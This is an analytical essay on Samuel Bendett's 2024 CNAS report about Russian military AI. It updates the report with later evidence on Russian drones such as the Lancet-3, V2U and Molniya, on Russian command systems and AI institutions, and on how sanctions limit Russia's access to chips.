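# Samuel Bendett's 2024 CNAS report on AI in Russia's confrontation with the West

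## The report, its evidence, and the priorities and institutions it describes

Samuel Bendett's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* examines what the Russian military wants from artificial intelligence (AI), how the war in Ukraine has affected those plans, and why Western governments should care. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report on 3 May 2024, and it covers events up to March of that year. Bendett expects Russia to lag behind the United States and China in AI in the near to middle term, partly because of sanctions and the departure of skilled workers. He still expects Russia to remain a capable power whose AI will cause the West real difficulty on the battlefield and in the wider political contest.

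Russian leaders had treated AI as important for some years before the report appeared. Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and the government adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2024. At first, the government treated AI as a scientific and economic matter. But according to *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), by 2020 Putin was calling AI development a military priority, needed to counter American and NATO advantages, and in 2021 the government put it among the priorities of its next long-term armaments programme.

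Bendett is an analyst in the Russia Studies Program at CNA, an American research organisation, and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. He speaks Russian at a native level. His CNAS profile also lists earlier research at the National Defense University for the office of the US defense secretary. In 2021 he co-wrote a study of Russia's AI sector that covered much of the same ground as the 2024 report. CNA produced that study for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

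The 2024 report has four sections and an appendix. Bendett begins with Russian ideas about military AI and Moscow's goals for it, then discusses how the war is changing both. He next covers the constraints on Russia and the Kremlin's efforts to get around them, and ends with the implications for American policymakers and defence planners. The appendix covers Russia's foreign partners.

### What Bendett worked from

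The report relies mainly on public Russian sources: official statements and announcements, Russian-language news coverage, and the writing of a community of serving and retired officers, scientists and academics who study future war professionally. Bendett described the same method in remarks that CNAS (2020) published four years earlier, saying that he used only on-the-record material from Russian-language media.

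Bendett acknowledges the weaknesses of this material. Russia has published less about its military technology since the invasion, and much of the relevant work is secret. The war has also shown that Russian forces could do much less than Russia claimed, and Bendett thinks the same is probably true of its AI. He found it hard to tell whether the Russian Ministry of Defense (MOD) had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. Speaking to Fox News in June 2024, he regretted the shortage of trustworthy information and the heavy reliance on Russian government statements. Rebekah Koffler, another analyst in the same article, warned that those statements are often exaggerated.

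An article by a Russian colonel on drone swarms is direct evidence of what Russian officers consider worth writing about, but it is weak evidence that anyone has built a swarm and may not even show what the MOD intends to buy. Puranen and Kukkola, who worked from similar journals, caution that the debates of Russian military scholars do not entirely match how the armed forces prepare for war. Through the 2010s, while the theorists imagined futuristic conflicts, the military went on planning and developing weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence.

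A later study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), uses more than official documents and leaders' statements. Bondar also followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed groups of engineers and volunteers who supply the front, and interviewed Ukrainian military personnel about the systems they face. These sources are also unclassified, but people who are trying to get a drone to work complain about specific faults, which officials announcing a programme seldom do, and Ukrainian soldiers have no reason to overstate the quality of Russian engineering. Bondar has the better evidence where the two disagree about what Russia has actually fielded, though Bendett's evidence on what the MOD has said it wants is hard to improve on.

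### What the military wants AI for

In Bendett's reading, the MOD's main emphasis is on drones, or uncrewed aerial vehicles, which fly by remote control, their own software, or both. The MOD is also investing in uncrewed land and sea systems, but the war has made aircraft the priority. It wants AI to make these aircraft more useful for C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance).

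Russian forces operate in the air, at sea, on the ground, in space and on computer networks, and their sensors produce more data than any staff can read. Software can, for instance, recognise a vehicle in a drone's video so that nobody has to watch all of it. The MOD also wants AI to combine and analyse reports from such software, and to help operators and commanders make decisions.

The Soviet military's interest in computer aids to command helps explain why Russian writers readily turn to this use of AI. Puranen and Kukkola write that Soviet and Russian forces have long used "automated systems of command and control" to help plan and manage operations. Even the most advanced of these systems follow predefined rules and fixed algorithms and do not learn. Russian military scholars hope AI will overcome these limits, and some already say it can make decisions with incomplete information as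 the situation changes.

The priorities predate the war. Bendett told Mind Matters (2020) that the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that funds experimental military technology, proposed four to the MOD in 2018: speech recognition, image recognition, control of autonomous military systems, and management of a weapon's life cycle. By 2020, the MOD had also settled on its stated reasons for wanting robots to supplement soldiers. Officials cited Russia's vast territory, long border, extreme climate and demographic problems.

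*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023), an essay for the Irish think tank Azure Forum, gives a fuller list for drones: AI in their control systems, swarms, and joint operation with crewed aircraft. Bendett adds that when Russian experts discuss practical applications, they mean "narrow" AI, which does one specific job. The 2024 report departs little from this, and the war changed the order of the priorities more than their content.

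Bendett also describes Russia's plans to use AI in information and cyber operations, and he thinks it is likely to use AI in the command of its nuclear forces.

### "Intellectualized" warfare and the human in the loop

The report's most distinctive term is "intellectualized" warfare, in which AI analyses data and advises commanders or partly replaces them. Russian military writers expect this stage to follow today's digital systems. In an earlier article, excerpted by CNAS (2022), Bendett explained that "digitization" means weapons with modern information technology for C4ISR, while "intellectualization" means the widespread use of AI capable of human-like creative thinking. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that people would then be left to watch the combat environment, analyse the decisions that robotic systems make, and monitor the issuing of attack commands.

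That is in tension with another claim in the report, that Russian military thinking keeps humans "firmly in the loop", meaning that a person must make or approve decisions, above all the decision to attack. Bendett reconciles the two by assigning them to different periods. In the near term, AI collects and sorts information and a commander decides. In the long term, according to the Russian discussion he follows, technology will first absorb and then replace human involvement in military operations. Bendett told Fox News that Russian developers envision a slow evolution towards having people "involved as little as possible". He added that some of the statements behind this view predate the invasion, and that the war has consumed manpower on a huge scale.

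This is a coherent summary of what Russians say, but it doesn't explain how one period turns into the other. A commander who must approve recommendations faster than he can examine them is only nominally in the loop, and that can happen without an announced change of policy. Bendett recognized this problem in 2023, writing that the rising speed of combat may affect an operator's ability to make the correct final decision. Puranen and Kukkola found Russian authors who expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop.

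In the press release issued with the report, CNAS (2024) attributes the near-term emphasis on human oversight to Russian military "doctrine", whereas Bendett wrote of "thinking". The wording matters because doctrine guides what an army does, which an officer's journal article does not necessarily do. The press release also omits the long-term expectation that machines will take over.

#### Why a network might not replace a commander

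Some people in the MOD doubt that AI could ever do a commander's job, and Bendett's 2023 essay sets out their reasoning. They argue that a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, learns from examples, which in the military case come from official documents, manuals and whatever experts know and can pass on. Its solutions will therefore stay within the bounds of those examples. But people under extreme stress sometimes find ingenious and very risky solutions that appear in no manual, and the network will ignore these or never learn them. A human commander can find them because he draws on a lifetime of experience, which, in the words Bendett quotes, "does not fit into any computer program in principle".

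The conclusion goes further than the premises, which show only that a network trained on field manuals will reproduce the approach in those manuals. To establish a limit "in principle", one would have to show that no other training could do better. But a program can also learn from thousands of simulated battles, and large language models are trained on much more than manuals. Bendett noted in the same essay that Russian military academics had so far written little about ChatGPT and generative AI, so the argument may have been based on older and smaller systems. By 2026, according to Bondar, Russian developers were adapting foreign open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, for government and military use.

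Russian theorists disagree about whether machines can have human qualities such as intuition. V. Burenok, whom Puranen and Kukkola describe as the leading Russian theorist of military AI, defines AI systems by their intuition, adaptability and capacity to teach themselves. These are roughly the qualities that sceptics think only people have. Bendett takes no side. He writes that if no machine can replicate human experience, AI will remain limited, however fast and precise its calculations.

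#### Do Russian officers use the term?

Puranen and Kukkola provide a useful check on Bendett's vocabulary. They collected articles from Russian military periodicals dated between 1 January 2014 and 14 October 2024 and added material from leading foreign policy journals. They then sorted the references to AI into themes and reduced these to seven "core assumptions" that Russian authors share. They did the same for China.

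The Russian assumptions are these:

- AI will "intellectualise" command and control.
- Robots will fill the battlefield.
- AI is an asymmetric technology, which can neutralise a stronger opponent's power at modest cost.
- Success in war and peace depends on information superiority.
- AI changes the quality of military power. Some authors expect it to make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective.
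- AI alters nuclear deterrence and strategic stability.
- A great power needs its own AI in order to remain sovereign.

They report that Russians do not yet generally speak of an "intellectualisation of warfare", though Russian views resemble in substance what Chinese authors mean by their equivalent term. Russians do use the word, but for narrower things such as command and control or procurement planning. In Bendett's 2023 essay, it is applied to weapons, tactics and concepts. Most Russian writers, unlike Chinese ones, have not gone on to use "intellectualized warfare" as the name of an era that the whole army is approaching. China's party and army leadership officially define the current form of warfare, and "intelligentised" warfare is the next form. Russian terminology is more varied, and authors dispute it.

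This corrects the emphasis, but not conclusively. The study is qualitative, and it cites only one Russian article, from 2020, for its point about the term. Its wider comparison does support the point. It finds that Russian thinkers give AI a supporting role in command, look less far ahead than Chinese thinkers, hardly discuss how AI might change the way an army is organised, and treat AI more as a new capability than as a transformation of war.

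That also bears on Bendett's account of the long term. Russian writers readily imagine robots that choose their own targets and act in groups, and in 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation said explicitly that robots would eventually replace human fighters. The evidence that the Russian military expects to replace its commanders is weaker. Bendett attributes that expectation to "some Russian experts".

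#### What Russia means by human control

Russia's diplomats have described a weaker form of human control than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the Russian Federation defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as a fully autonomous uncrewed device, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat and support missions without any involvement of an operator. The exception could be large, because a government could exclude loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then destroy themselves in striking a target, by classing them as ordnance.

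The same document describes human control as an important constraint on such weapons but leaves its form to each state. A 2025 submission by the Russian Federation on military AI takes the same position, saying that states can ensure control "by means other than direct control". These include greater reliability, limits on target types and on the duration and area of operation, realistic testing, trained personnel, timely deactivation, and supervision of manufacturing. The weapon must allow for intervention by a human operator "or the upper-level control system". Responsibility rests with the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use.

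Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) that, on the Russian view, a commander can keep oversight through mission planning and the power to abort, without being in the loop for every engagement. An officer could send a weapon into a fixed area, for a fixed time, against a fixed class of targets, and still count as being in control while the machine picked the individual target. Russia lists continuous monitoring by an operator in both submissions, but only among measures that could reduce risk, and it rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" as political. Bendett's "firmly in the loop" fairly describes what MOD officials and military authors say, but it overstates what Russia has committed itself to.

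### Documents and institutions

One of the two MOD documents that stand out in the CNAS report is a programme for military robotics through 2025, which the ministry launched in 2014. Bendett describes it as the main roadmap for robots in the air, on land and at sea. The programme is classified, and his footnote for it cites a news item from December 2014. He is openly inferring when he writes that it "no doubt" discusses autonomy and AI, and that the ministry is probably revising it because of the war.

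The other document, which is public, is a concept the MOD adopted on 26 July 2022 for how the armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI. Russia presented it at the United Nations in March 2023. That year Bendett described it as the only official public MOD document to touch on AI across the military, and wrote that it enshrines human control over many aspects of military AI. Russia still cited it in its 2025 submission.

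The Advanced Research Foundation, which dates from 2012, resembles DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. It develops technologies and proofs of concept whether or not the army ever fields them. ERA Technopolis, which Bendett also described to Mind Matters, is a 75-acre military research campus on the Black Sea coast. Its AI laboratory develops, trains and tests neural networks, and in July 2022 it hosted a Ministry of Defense discussion on machine vision, pattern recognition and AI in weapons development. In September 2022 the ministry opened an artificial intelligence department to coordinate research and purchasing. Bendett compared it to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and thought the new department might also be able to choose which projects to fund.

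The founding of a department shows that the ministry considered AI important enough to organise, and perhaps that earlier efforts had overlapped, but it does not show whether the department's neural networks work. Before the invasion, MOD officials had complained of too little technical competence and of decision-makers unprepared to introduce AI. Bendett expected the loss of IT workers after February 2022 to worsen these problems.

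### What Moscow has added since

Bendett wrote in 2024 that the Russian government was speeding up a centralised approach to AI and forcing the military and civilian sectors to cooperate more closely. Centralisation has since gone much further. On 7 May 2024, four days after the report came out, Putin signed a decree on national development goals that names uncrewed systems, autonomous vehicles and AI as critical technologies.

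In November 2025 Putin called critical dependence on foreign AI systems unacceptable and ordered the creation of a central headquarters to direct the AI industry. The following month Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said the government had a proposal ready. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the headquarters would direct and monitor the introduction of generative AI in every industry and region. The paper also notes that the government had already set up a headquarters in 2023 to oversee how instructions were carried out, and that no one had explained what would become of it. Bondar describes the new body, the National AI Headquarters, as standing above the ministries.

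A presidential commission on AI followed in February 2026. Its members include ministers and representatives of companies such as the bank Sber and the technology firm Yandex (Balakirev, *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ вместо Григоренко*, 2026). Maxim Oreshkin of the presidential staff and Dmitry Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister, led its second meeting in July (Kremlin, *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, 2026). On 26 November Putin replaced Grigorenko as co-chair with Dmitry Chernyshenko, another deputy prime minister. The same day he proposed another update of the national AI strategy (Kommersant, *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ*, 2026).

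The term of the 2014 military robotics programme has ended, and the clearest public sign of what will follow is the state armaments programme for 2027–2036. According to a Kremlin statement in TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*, the new programme will make wide use of AI, and its priorities include strategic nuclear forces, space systems, air defence, communications, electronic warfare (the jamming and deceiving of radio links and sensors) and uncrewed systems.

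Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the headquarters and the commission matter to the armed forces, because their public work is mostly civilian. Bondar thinks it highly likely that state investment in AI and drones adds to military capability, but concedes that classified programmes are largely hidden. Some of Bondar's other findings fit less well with Bendett's account of foundations, campuses and departments. The companies that integrate AI most successfully sell to both civilian and military customers, which gives them more data and more chances to test. Many of the drones also originate outside the formal defence industry. Volunteers and civilian engineers build them, soldiers try them at the front, and the state then pays to standardise and mass-produce the ones that work.

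## AI on the battlefield in Ukraine

In the CNAS report, Bendett writes that it is difficult to estimate whether the Russian Ministry of Defense has used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine at all. He also writes that the military is giving loitering munitions, aerial drones and certain ground robots "greater capabilities that include AI". Around the time of publication, he went further on the first point, saying there had been very few actual uses, if any.

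The two claims are compatible, since an army can spend years adding AI to a weapon before using it in combat, and outsiders may not notice when it does. Their accuracy depends on what counts as AI. If the term includes software that keeps a drone pointed at a target its pilot has chosen, Russia had probably used AI in combat some months before Bendett's cut-off date of March 2024. If it covers only software that chooses the target, the first substantial evidence dates from 2025.

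There is much less evidence about ground robots. In late 2025 Bendett told Jacobsen, in *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, that uncrewed ground vehicles had taken over supply runs and the evacuation of wounded soldiers. These jobs are useful, but a person can do them by radio control, without AI.

### What people mean by an "AI drone"

Writers use the term for three quite different arrangements:

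- Remote control. A pilot watches the drone's video and steers it all the way to the target. Software may help, for instance by marking vehicles on the screen.
- Terminal guidance. The pilot chooses a target, the software memorises what it looks like, and the drone follows that image over the last stretch, even if the pilot loses contact.
- Autonomous target selection. Nobody points out the target. The software searches the video for kinds of object it has learned to recognise and steers at one of them.

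Electronic warfare is the main reason designers move away from remote control. A radio-controlled drone must receive commands and send back video, and the enemy can jam either signal. Terminal guidance solves part of the problem, because jamming the link no longer matters once the pilot has picked a target. But it doesn't help if jamming cuts the link before the camera is close enough to lock on. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained that Russia placed its jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch. Another Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres away.

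Designers can remove the radio link between drone and pilot altogether, which leaves the enemy nothing to jam. The drone navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, and because no pilot is watching, software also has to find the target. A drone that transmits nothing can't be found by detectors that pick up radio signals. Removing the link can also help protect drone operators, who Bendett points out are themselves targets.

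Fibre-optic cable is an alternative to autonomy for drones that cannot rely on a radio link. In 2024 Russia began using drones that the pilot steers through a trailing cable, and Ukraine soon copied them. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies turned to these drones when machine vision proved slow to mature. The cable adds weight and reduces range and payload, but it keeps a person in control with fairly simple technology.

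A drone without a link to a pilot may be flying to a fixed point rather than choosing its own target. In *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN recall that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images with stored pictures of the terrain in the 1980s. A missing antenna rules out a pilot, but to show that software selected the target, investigators also need to know what the software was looking for, or to see the drone do something that a stored route cannot explain.

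### The Lancet-3

The Lancet-3 is a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, a Russian company linked to the Kalashnikov arms group. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia first used drones with machine vision when it introduced the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. The institute relies on combat video and press reports rather than captured hardware. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Other footage shows hits on artillery and rocket launchers, but no attempts to hit camouflaged targets. By February 2024, Western experts were questioning how automated the weapon was.

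The miss is arguably better evidence that software was steering than a hit would have been, because a successful strike looks much the same whether a person or software is in control. The miss also suggests that the software didn't work very well.

Bondar also cites a Lancet operator who told a Russian interviewer that he can switch on a feature called "Ira" during the final approach and that it "takes over and does the job". Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA advertises for its civilian drones, which use it to spot fires and faults in energy infrastructure. The similar names suggest that the military and civilian drones share software, but they don't establish how much.

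ZALA has also publicised a Lancet strike on a fast-moving Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told Bondar's team that the flight path suggested a human pilot. Usually, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets, people at a ground station choose one, and the Lancet receives the target's coordinates and picture. So the Lancet probably has terminal guidance, of uneven quality, but there is no good evidence that it selects targets.

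That is enough to qualify Bendett's remark that there were very few uses. The videos were public before his report appeared, but the experts already had doubts about what they showed, so his caution was reasonable.

### The V2U

The evidence for autonomous target selection is much stronger for the V2U, a small winged drone that carries up to three kilograms of explosive. Bondar relies on findings from Ukrainian military intelligence and civilian specialists, who took apart captured drones. Those recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems that an operator could have used to communicate with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to analyse video in flight, which reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available program for finding objects in images.

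Bondar concludes from this that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. If the Ukrainian examinations were sound, the later drones had no link. The onboard computer shows that the drone could select targets, but examiners cannot tell from a wreck how reliably it does so or how often it picks the wrong target.

The V2U drone's behaviour in groups is less certain. A Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist reported six of them flying together on 18 May 2025, with their wings painted different colours. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day at the time, in test groups of two to six. When air defences shoot one down, the rest reportedly scatter and regroup. Bondar suggests that each drone uses its camera to recognise the others by their markings, which would let them coordinate without radio, but calls this explanation "inferential"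 and says it cannot be confirmed.

The most striking incident also dates from May 2025. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Bondar treats this as group decision-making by the drones. But V2Us captured later, in June and July, still carried modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven. The best evidence of V2Us flying without a link to an operator comes from different drones, several months later.

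Nearly everything known about the V2U comes from Ukraine. Bendett told Jacobsen that Russia does not publicly acknowledge the V2U. He also said that most drones on both sides remained under human control and that onboard software adapted poorly to even small, rapid changes on the battlefield.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

The V2U was a specialised and fairly obscure weapon. The next drone to appear without an antenna was the Molniya, which Russia launches in large numbers. Its original terminal guidance was basic. After the operator locked on to a target, the software followed a high-contrast moving object without distinguishing a tank from a van. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version now has this function.

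On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported a Molniya drone that carried only a camera and a computer. He had seen the same setup in the V2U and called seeing it on the Molniya a bad sign, according to Internetua's *Це поганий знак* (2026). Two days later he said that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers at Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors did not work against them (Buyanova, *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны «Молния» с ИИ*, 2026).

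On 6 July a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators had examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas to link them to an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

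The drone's onboard computer was not encrypted. Investigators found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise. They believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the software picks the final target once it arrives. This drone was reportedly looking for propane tanks, but according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

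Outside evidence supports some of this. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computer in each, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The most important claim, that the software was choosing among objects it recognised, rests on the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code. Their reading is plausible, and it is better evidence than a missing antenna or a powerful chip alone. Still, officials in Kyiv have an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons, and independent access to the code would make the case much stronger.

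The headline on Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is therefore a little too strong. People chose the petrol station, and the software chose only what to hit there. It does not seem to have targeted the victims, who died because the drone flew badly. Anna Nadibaidze, who researches military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, argues in Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026) that the "killer robot" framing misses what matters about the strike. The details support her at least in that the software was reportedly trained to find tanks of gas, and nobody has shown that it was targeting people.

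It is also unclear in what sense the strike was a first. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, suggests it may be the first time Russia deployed a drone that could attack based entirely on what its onboard AI determined. The V2U makes that doubtful, and Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia since May. In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is itself testing AI that selects targets.

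By July 2026, the weapon had become much cheaper. Lancets are commonly estimated to cost $50,000 each, while the first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, and a computer like the one in the wreckage adds a few hundred dollars. Autonomous target selection can be worth adding to a drone that cheap even if it isn't very reliable, at least for an army willing to accept the mistakes.

### Where the useful drones came from

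Bendett writes that the invasion of Ukraine exposed serious deficiencies in the Russian military, which suffered heavy losses of people and equipment and a series of setbacks in 2022 and 2023. He thinks these failures explain why the government was centralising AI development and forcing military and civilian bodies to cooperate, but he warns that it was too early for definitive conclusions because the war was still going on.

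The government centralised, at least on paper, but Bondar's case studies suggest that the most useful drones did not come from central direction.

Kronshtadt, a company that depends heavily on state contracts, had been advertising ambitious AI since 2021. It proposed a large combat drone that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones, reassigning their tasks in flight. Bondar found no public evidence that any such swarm had reached the front, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm one. When Ukrainian specialists examined Kronshtadt's Orion, a large reconnaissance and strike drone already in service, they found no sign of the advanced onboard computing that AI would normally require. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

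Civilian engineers and volunteers first built the Molniya drone in garages from foam, plywood and commercial electronics, and the first reports of its use in combat date from May 2024. The state then paid to expand production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model, compared with roughly 400 Lancets.

In 2022 the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel, a volunteer group that went on to open drone schools in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. The Russian defence ministry was slow to adapt its own training. In August 2024 it set up Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre modelled partly on groups like Archangel and staffed in part by absorbing volunteer units. In 2025 Rubicon became the flagship of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a new branch of the armed forces.

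The cooperation Bendett describes is real, but "forcing" is the wrong word for much of it. Civilians were already building drones and teaching soldiers to fly them, often because official bodies were not doing so.

It is unclear whether the state can keep drawing on these developers. The Institute for the Study of War warned in June 2025 that tighter Kremlin control could take away the independence that had made them inventive. Moscow had already restricted volunteers' visits to the front and their fundraising, it said. It also cited a drone centre that the MOD established at the base of the Sudoplatov volunteer battalion in late 2023, which reportedly produced cheap, ineffective drones that Ukraine could easily jam. The Molniya's later success suggests that state backing doesn't always lead to poor drones.

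### From one command system to many small programs

The war has also changed what Russia is trying to build for its commanders. Bondar examined this in *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, an earlier paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Since the early 2000s the MOD had been working towards a single automated system to link sensors, headquarters and weapons at every level. It wrote detailed technical standards and adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, but never got a complete system working at the front.

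CSIS puts most of the blame on organisation. The MOD relied on Soviet-era research institutes that were good at missiles and poor at software. Developers often started work without knowing everything users needed, partly because the ministry still collected that information through paper questionnaires. One earlier system for front-line units was used in exercises in 2016 and went into production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable and it was easy to jam.

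Since the invasion, Russia has prioritized smaller programs for particular jobs. Glaz/Groza is the clearest example. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz, the program on the operator's controller, works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet or laptop running Groza. Groza uses stored tables for each type of weapon to calculate how the gun should fire. When the first shell lands, the operator moves the crosshair to the point of impact and Groza corrects the aim. The system cuts the time from spotting a target to hitting it from hours to a few minutes.

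Hardly any of this needs AI. The calculation is conventional ballistics, and people choose the target and fire the gun. Ordinary software can make an army much faster, so faster Russian strikes are weak evidence of better Russian AI.

Svod, a system Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced in August 2025, is meant to give front-line units a shared picture of the battlefield. Russia planned to begin trials that autumn and then extend the system to all operational units. CSIS could not establish whether Svod was new or a reworking of failed systems, and suggests judging it by whether Russian units start making decisions faster.

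AI is more directly involved in the drone data that the MOD began collecting in 2025. Belousov ordered a database of the losses that drones inflict, and staff later showed him software that gathers video and results from drone crews. The footage carries each operator's personal number so that instructors can follow a pilot's progress, and it is also used to train AI. CSIS learned much of this from an MOD video that it considers probable propaganda. The aim is credible, but the video is poor evidence of how well the system works.

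Russian specialists rate AI using technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for basic research to 9 for proven operational use. They put computer vision and the analysis of other sensor data at 6 to 9, but the processing of written language at only 1 to 3. The gap makes sense because the war supplies plenty of video of vehicles, and a strike quickly shows whether the software recognised one. A program that reads orders and intelligence reports has to interpret context and intent, and the military had no certified tool for doing so.

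The weakness matters because commanders spend so much time on paperwork. One Russian analysis found that preparing, presenting and approving documents took up more than 55 per cent of the time allotted to planning and carrying out a mission. It also matters for the "intellectualized" warfare that Bendett describes. Russia has made most progress with AI that recognises objects such as trucks, but AI that advises commanders depends heavily on technology that Russia's own specialists consider experimental. Open-weight language models may help Russia catch up.

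Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. Nadibaidze told Meduza in November 2026 that Russia still trailed Ukraine in military AI, but that this did not make it less of a threat. She also urged caution in reading Russian military journals and state media.

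## Sanctions, lost specialists and foreign technology

Bendett argues that Western sanctions and export controls have shut Russia out of certain established supply chains, so it has to reorganise its high-tech research quickly. Many IT workers left after the invasion, which "may widen the gap" between what the government wants and what it can do. Moscow is responding by trying to replace imports, setting up investment funds for AI companies, paying for training at universities and relying on China. Bendett concludes that the war and the sanctions constrain Russian AI "to a certain extent".

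Bendett had been more pessimistic in April 2022, when he wrote in Defense One's *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* (2022) that sanctions, the exit of foreign companies and the loss of IT workers "may hobble" Russian AI research for years. He thought these losses might be too much for a young industry even with state support. Russian universities had lost their foreign research partners, and he was not sure that China could replace the products Western firms had withdrawn. But he expected research to continue, and he thought outsiders could hardly estimate how sanctions would affect classified military work.

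In June 2024, Bendett told Fox News that Russia "can evade many of the sanctions" through willing partners or partners unaware of certain transactions. He thought Russia would probably keep its access to the necessary technology as long as it could trade with countries such as China and India.

Evidence of sanctions evasion built up between Bendett's 2022 essay and the interview. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), customs records from February to December 2022 show that Russian companies made more than 3,000 semiconductor purchases worth at least $100,000 each, and 70 per cent were of American chipmakers' products. Russia is also behind for reasons other than sanctions. Bendett's essay lists problems from the year before the invasion, including a shortage of specialists, little venture capital and dependence on imports.

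### Chips for drones and chips for data centres

Sanctions have very differently affected the two main uses of AI chips, which are training large models and running AI on drones. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once, while a drone needs one small computer.

Before the war, Russian companies bought GPUs from abroad. According to To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, the Wall Street Journal analysed United Nations trade data and found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war. The real fall may be smaller, since official trade data can miss goods that smugglers mislabel or reroute. But people in the industry also described a shortage, saying that intermediaries could get advanced chips, but not in large numbers.

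T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* explains why Russia struggles to smuggle in chips at scale. Small trading firms can find even Nvidia's H100, a powerful data-centre chip, because hundreds of thousands exist and nobody can track them all. Chips become easier to smuggle as they become more common, but by then they are no longer new, so Russia stays two or three years behind. Very large orders also attract attention from sanctions enforcers. Grey imports might supply 10,000 processors but are unlikely to supply 200,000.

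Some shipments have still been large. Bondar cites reporting from 2024 that Indian companies, including a drug maker, had sent Russia advanced servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other components. Supply seems to have tightened since. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports a sharp fall in GPU servers arriving through parallel imports (those made without the manufacturer's consent), but the figures come from a single company, Kodik, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Ukraine has added to the shortage by attacking data centres that house the chips. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes drone strikes in October 2026 on data centres belonging to Sber and Yandex.

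Sources disagree more about drone chips. Buksha (2025), in *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI*, writes that Russia can easily import small computers such as Nvidia's Jetson through the grey market, and that military AI doesn't need much computing power anyway. T-invariant agrees about the computing power but thinks sanctions are a serious obstacle to mass production, because a factory can't plan around a part that goes out of supply and later returns in a slightly different version.

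Later events support Buksha's view on availability, because Russia has put Jetsons in the V2U and the much more common Molniya. But nobody can tell from wreckage how many more drones Russia would have equipped if the chips had been easier to buy.

### Technological sovereignty in practice

The Kremlin calls its long-term answer "technological sovereignty." In a 2023 essay excerpted by CNAS (2023), Bendett defines this as less dependence on imported Western technology and more ability to produce key systems at home. Russia's results so far have been poor, and they are worst in chips.

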